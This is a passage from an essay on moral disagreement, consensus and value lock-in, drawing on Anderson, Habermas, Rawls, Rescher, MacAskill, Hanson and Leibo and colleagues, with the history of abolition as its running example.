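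Anderson later applied the idea to the end of slavery. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), she describes how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all had to try out some system of free labour after emancipation. In Jamaica, many freed people left the sugar plantations to farm for themselves, and sugar production fell. Planters could call this a failure, but it was a success to people who had wanted to work for themselves. The sugar figures alone couldn't settle whether emancipation had gone well, because that depended on what people thought freedom was for. Anderson argues that experiments are more likely to correct moral biases if everyone affected helps to design and interpret them.

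Slavery met none of these conditions for enslaved people. They hadn't chosen it, couldn't leave, and few could publish an account of it. So slaveholders in many countries learned very little from centuries of slavery about whether it was wrong.

### The case for moral agreement

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that a moral norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a discussion where nobody is excluded or coerced and only the better argument counts. He applied this to questions of justice, but didn't expect people to agree about what kind of life is best.

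Under Habermas's test, unanimity among slaveholders is no evidence that slavery is acceptable, because the people they enslaved had no say. A consensus that met his conditions would also be less fragile than one based on habit, since people would have reached it by answering each other's objections. But no real discussion includes everyone a norm will affect, some of whom aren't yet born. Any actual agreement could therefore be mistaken, and a dissenter with a new objection gives people a reason to reopen the question.

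Realists may also see agreement as evidence of moral truth. According to *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (Anderson, 2013), the belief that people have a right not to be enslaved became a nearly worldwide consensus during the nineteenth century. If many societies had reached this conclusion separately, their agreement would be strong evidence for it, just as agreement among ten independent jurors is strong evidence for their verdict.

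But the historian Christopher Leslie Brown says they didn't. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that there was no lasting or successful moral campaign against slavery anywhere until the British one of the eighteenth century. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he traces that campaign's beginnings to the circumstances of the American Revolution and its aftermath. Many other countries then gave up slavery under British pressure. The worldwide consensus may therefore be more like an information cascade than a set of separate judgments.

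Forethought has further doubts about treating moral convergence as evidence. Trade and the fear of war give countries reasons to conform, and people with modern values will naturally think values have improved. People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, but they may be far apart after 100 miles.

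Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes judging a moral change by the process that led to it, such as one that reduced people's biases, rather than by how many people agree with it. For example, *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes John Newton, a deeply religious slave trader who had no scruples about his work and came to look back on it with horror only when abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously. Abolitionists also brought testimony from sailors and former slaves to people who had never had to hear it. That process is a better reason to think abolition was moral progress than the number of countries that followed, though a single successful campaign can't show how often such processes lead people to the truth.

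The best reason to want moral agreement is that harm continues while people disagree about it. The Sentience Institute, which studies social movements, dates the founding of the British Abolition Committee to 1787, the abolition of the slave trade to 1807 and the abolition of slavery to 1833. British ships probably carried more than 600,000 captives across the Atlantic between 1787 and 1807, and about 800,000 people in the colonies were still enslaved in 1833. If everyone in Parliament had agreed with the committee in 1787, most of this suffering could have stopped decades earlier.

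However, slavery would probably have lasted even longer if nobody in Britain had disagreed with it. Enslaved people had always resisted, so the earlier agreement existed only among people with political influence. Dissent was valuable because it challenged that agreement, though the disagreement that remained did harm by delaying the end of slavery.

It would have been wrong for Britain to allow slavery on a few plantations after 1833 in case abolition was a mistake, because that hedge would have required holding people against their will. A society can keep the arguments for slavery in its libraries, and even let people repeat them, without allowing anyone to own slaves. Mill's limit on injuring others similarly allows a much wider variety of opinions than of conduct.

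### Reasonable people who don't agree

In *Pluralism* (1993), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued against Habermas that neither rationality nor social order requires consensus. People have had different experiences, so the same reasoning can lead them to different conclusions. Rescher thought each person should hold the view that their own experience best supports, rather than treat all views as equally good, and accept that others will do the same. A union and an employer can sign a contract that each thinks unfair in a different way, because both prefer it to a strike.

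John Rawls explained in *Political Liberalism* (1993) why moral disagreement lasts even among reasonable people. The evidence is often complex, moral concepts are vague, and people's experiences affect how they weigh considerations. Free institutions therefore tend to produce many incompatible religions and philosophies, and Rawls thought only oppression by the state could keep a whole society committed to one of them.

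Both arguments make moral unanimity look unlikely or suspicious, but they don't show that disagreement helps anyone find the truth. Rescher and Rawls mostly describe how to live with disagreement. That supports tolerance, and would do so even if dissent didn't protect against shared mistakes.

Disagreement is more useful for some tasks than for others. In *Deliberation and disagreement* (2015), Hélène Landemore and Scott Page distinguish solving problems from making predictions. A group trying to make a bridge safe benefits from members who approach the problem differently, but once someone finds a good solution, the others can usually recognise it, so the discussion can reasonably end in consensus. A group predicting how many people will use the bridge should be more wary of agreeing, because if its members give up their separate estimates too early, their errors can no longer cancel out.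 Landemore and Page recommend that such a group end its discussion with what they call positive dissensus. Landemore's *Majority Rule and the Wisdom of Crowds* likewise treats deliberation as a tool for solving problems and majority rule as a tool for prediction.

In both tasks, the members share a goal, either a safe bridge or an accurate number. When people differ about what they want, variety may not even help them choose. Suppose three councillors must decide whether to spend a windfall on a library, a clinic or a park. The first ranks the options in that order. The second ranks the clinic first, then the park, then the library. The third ranks the park first, then the library, then the clinic. Two councillors prefer the library to the clinic, two prefer the clinic to the park, and two prefer the park to the library, so whatever they choose, two of them would prefer the same alternative.

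Many moral disputes combine questions of value with questions of fact. People who disagree about prisons may differ over both what punishment is for and whether longer sentences prevent crime. Their disagreement can improve the answer to the second question without bringing them closer to agreement on the first.

### Values that stop changing

If moral variety is useful because it helps people correct their mistakes, the worst outcome would be for one set of values to take over permanently. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill calls this *value lock-in*. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* quotes his definition, which covers any event that makes one system of values, or one group of such systems, last "for an extremely long time."

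MacAskill compares Chinese philosophy during the Hundred Schools of Thought, which began about 2,600 years ago, to molten glass. Confucians competed with several rival schools, and Chinese philosophy could have taken many shapes. By the Song dynasty it had set, and change was much harder. MacAskill thinks the whole world is now in a similar period. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), Schliesser points out that historians also call the Hundred Schools era the Warring States period, so its intellectual variety came with a great deal of violence.

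Values have always changed, partly because rulers die, children differ from their parents and rival states compete. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, argues that technology could remove these causes of change. A government could give an advanced AI system the goal of enforcing a constitution and keep copies of it to check that the goal never changed. Rulers might live indefinitely, or design successors who shared their values. A dictator with no rivals would also never have to hear an opposing argument.

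Such a government wouldn't need permanent control at the start. Suppose it has a 90% chance of surviving its first ten years, and uses them to secure a 90% chance of surviving the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. It would have a 35% chance of lasting more than 10,000 years. If the risk instead stayed at 10% every ten years, the government would have a 35% chance of lasting a century.

The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical of value lock-in. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he notes that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, but their values often change greatly. He also doubts that any one power will take over the world. The likelihood of lock-in depends on technology that nobody has yet used to lock in values, but even a small chance matters if the mistake would be permanent. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued that locking in today's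 best guesses forever would risk including errors we can't yet see.

He hopes that people will debate their values for a long time before doing anything irreversible. But he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that what is morally right has only a weak influence on what people believe. *Convergence and Compromise* gives further reasons for doubt. If realism is true, the right view might be so strange that people who discovered it would not want to act on it. If anti-realism is true, people have little reason to end up with the same view.

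Moorhouse and MacAskill are therefore more hopeful about compromise. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar world, while a minority wants as much happiness in the universe as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and let the minority have the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Forethought considers minorities as small as one person in a million. But as in the prediction market, the minority has to exist and have some resources, so concentrated power would make the arrangement less likely to work.

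Compromise doesn't always help. If two groups each want all the available resources for incompatible purposes, they have little to trade. One group could also threaten to do something the other thinks is terrible in order to get its way, and a majority could ban what the minority cares about.

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing...* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, mostly researchers at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, object to plans for aligning AI with a single set of human values. Such plans often assume that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree. Leibo and colleagues call this the *Axiom of Rational Convergence*, and think people can reject it just as mathematicians can build a consistent geometry without Euclid's assumption about parallel lines. They treat disagreement as permanent and want different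 communities to shape the norms of the AI systems they use.

Leibo and colleagues, following the philosopher Richard Rorty, compare moral progress to people sewing a quilt together. The stitches are courts, legislatures and habits of compromise, which people can accept without sharing any deeper values. Leibo and colleagues also point out that many disagreements have persisted as education, information and freedom increased, but this is evidence about real conditions, and the axiom concerns ideal ones.

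They also say they reject the distinction between fact and opinion in important ways, but they still separate disputes that better information might settle from clashes between worldviews. A society dealing with measles needs to tell the two apart, because a compromise between communities doesn't change how many people each case infects.

Moral arrangements that prevent conflict can also hold an unjust society together. If there are moral truths, such a society can be peaceful and varied but still catastrophically wrong. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that stability can come from coercion, the self-interest of powerful people or inertia. All three helped slavery last for centuries, and the conflict over it in the United States ended in a civil war. Anyone who judged moral arrangements mainly by how well they prevent destabilising conflict might have told the abolitionists to stop.

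### Agreeing to protect disagreement

Nearly everyone who defends moral variety still wants people to agree about something. Rawls hoped that citizens with different religions and philosophies would each find their own reasons to support the same principles of justice, which he called an overlapping consensus. Leibo and colleagues rely on widely shared procedures and on the condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox", in which society has to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

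One can consistently want everyone to follow a rule that lets them disagree about other things, just as rival football teams can accept the same referee. But such a rule isn't neutral. Schliesser, in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), argues that preserving a plurality of values is different from accepting deep moral disagreement, which means tolerating people who are closed-minded and dislike moral exploration. A review, *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, adds that openness and flexibility are often controversial themselves, and that future generations may regret them.

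Enforcing the rule is risky too. Hanson warns that a central power strong enough to limit competition between values might itself stop those values from ever changing. A society could reduce this risk by dividing enforcement among many authorities, but some of them might then fail to protect people who want to leave an oppressive community.

The belief that dissent protects against shared mistakes could itself be a shared mistake. If everyone held it without question, nobody would notice if it were false or stopped being true. A consistent defender of dissent should therefore want nearly everyone to act on this belief but be glad that a few people argue against it.

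It is harder to decide how easily later generations should be able to repeal the rule. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. Like the Corwin Amendment, which would have protected a mistake, it tries to bind later generations, but it protects their ability to discover and correct other mistakes. Williams prefers laws that lapse unless people who have lived under them choose to renew them, and *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) also considers explicitly temporary commitments. Both approaches let later generations correct a bad rule but also discard a good one. If each generation had a 5% chance of failing to renew the protection of dissent, that protection would have only a 36% chance of lasting 20 generations.
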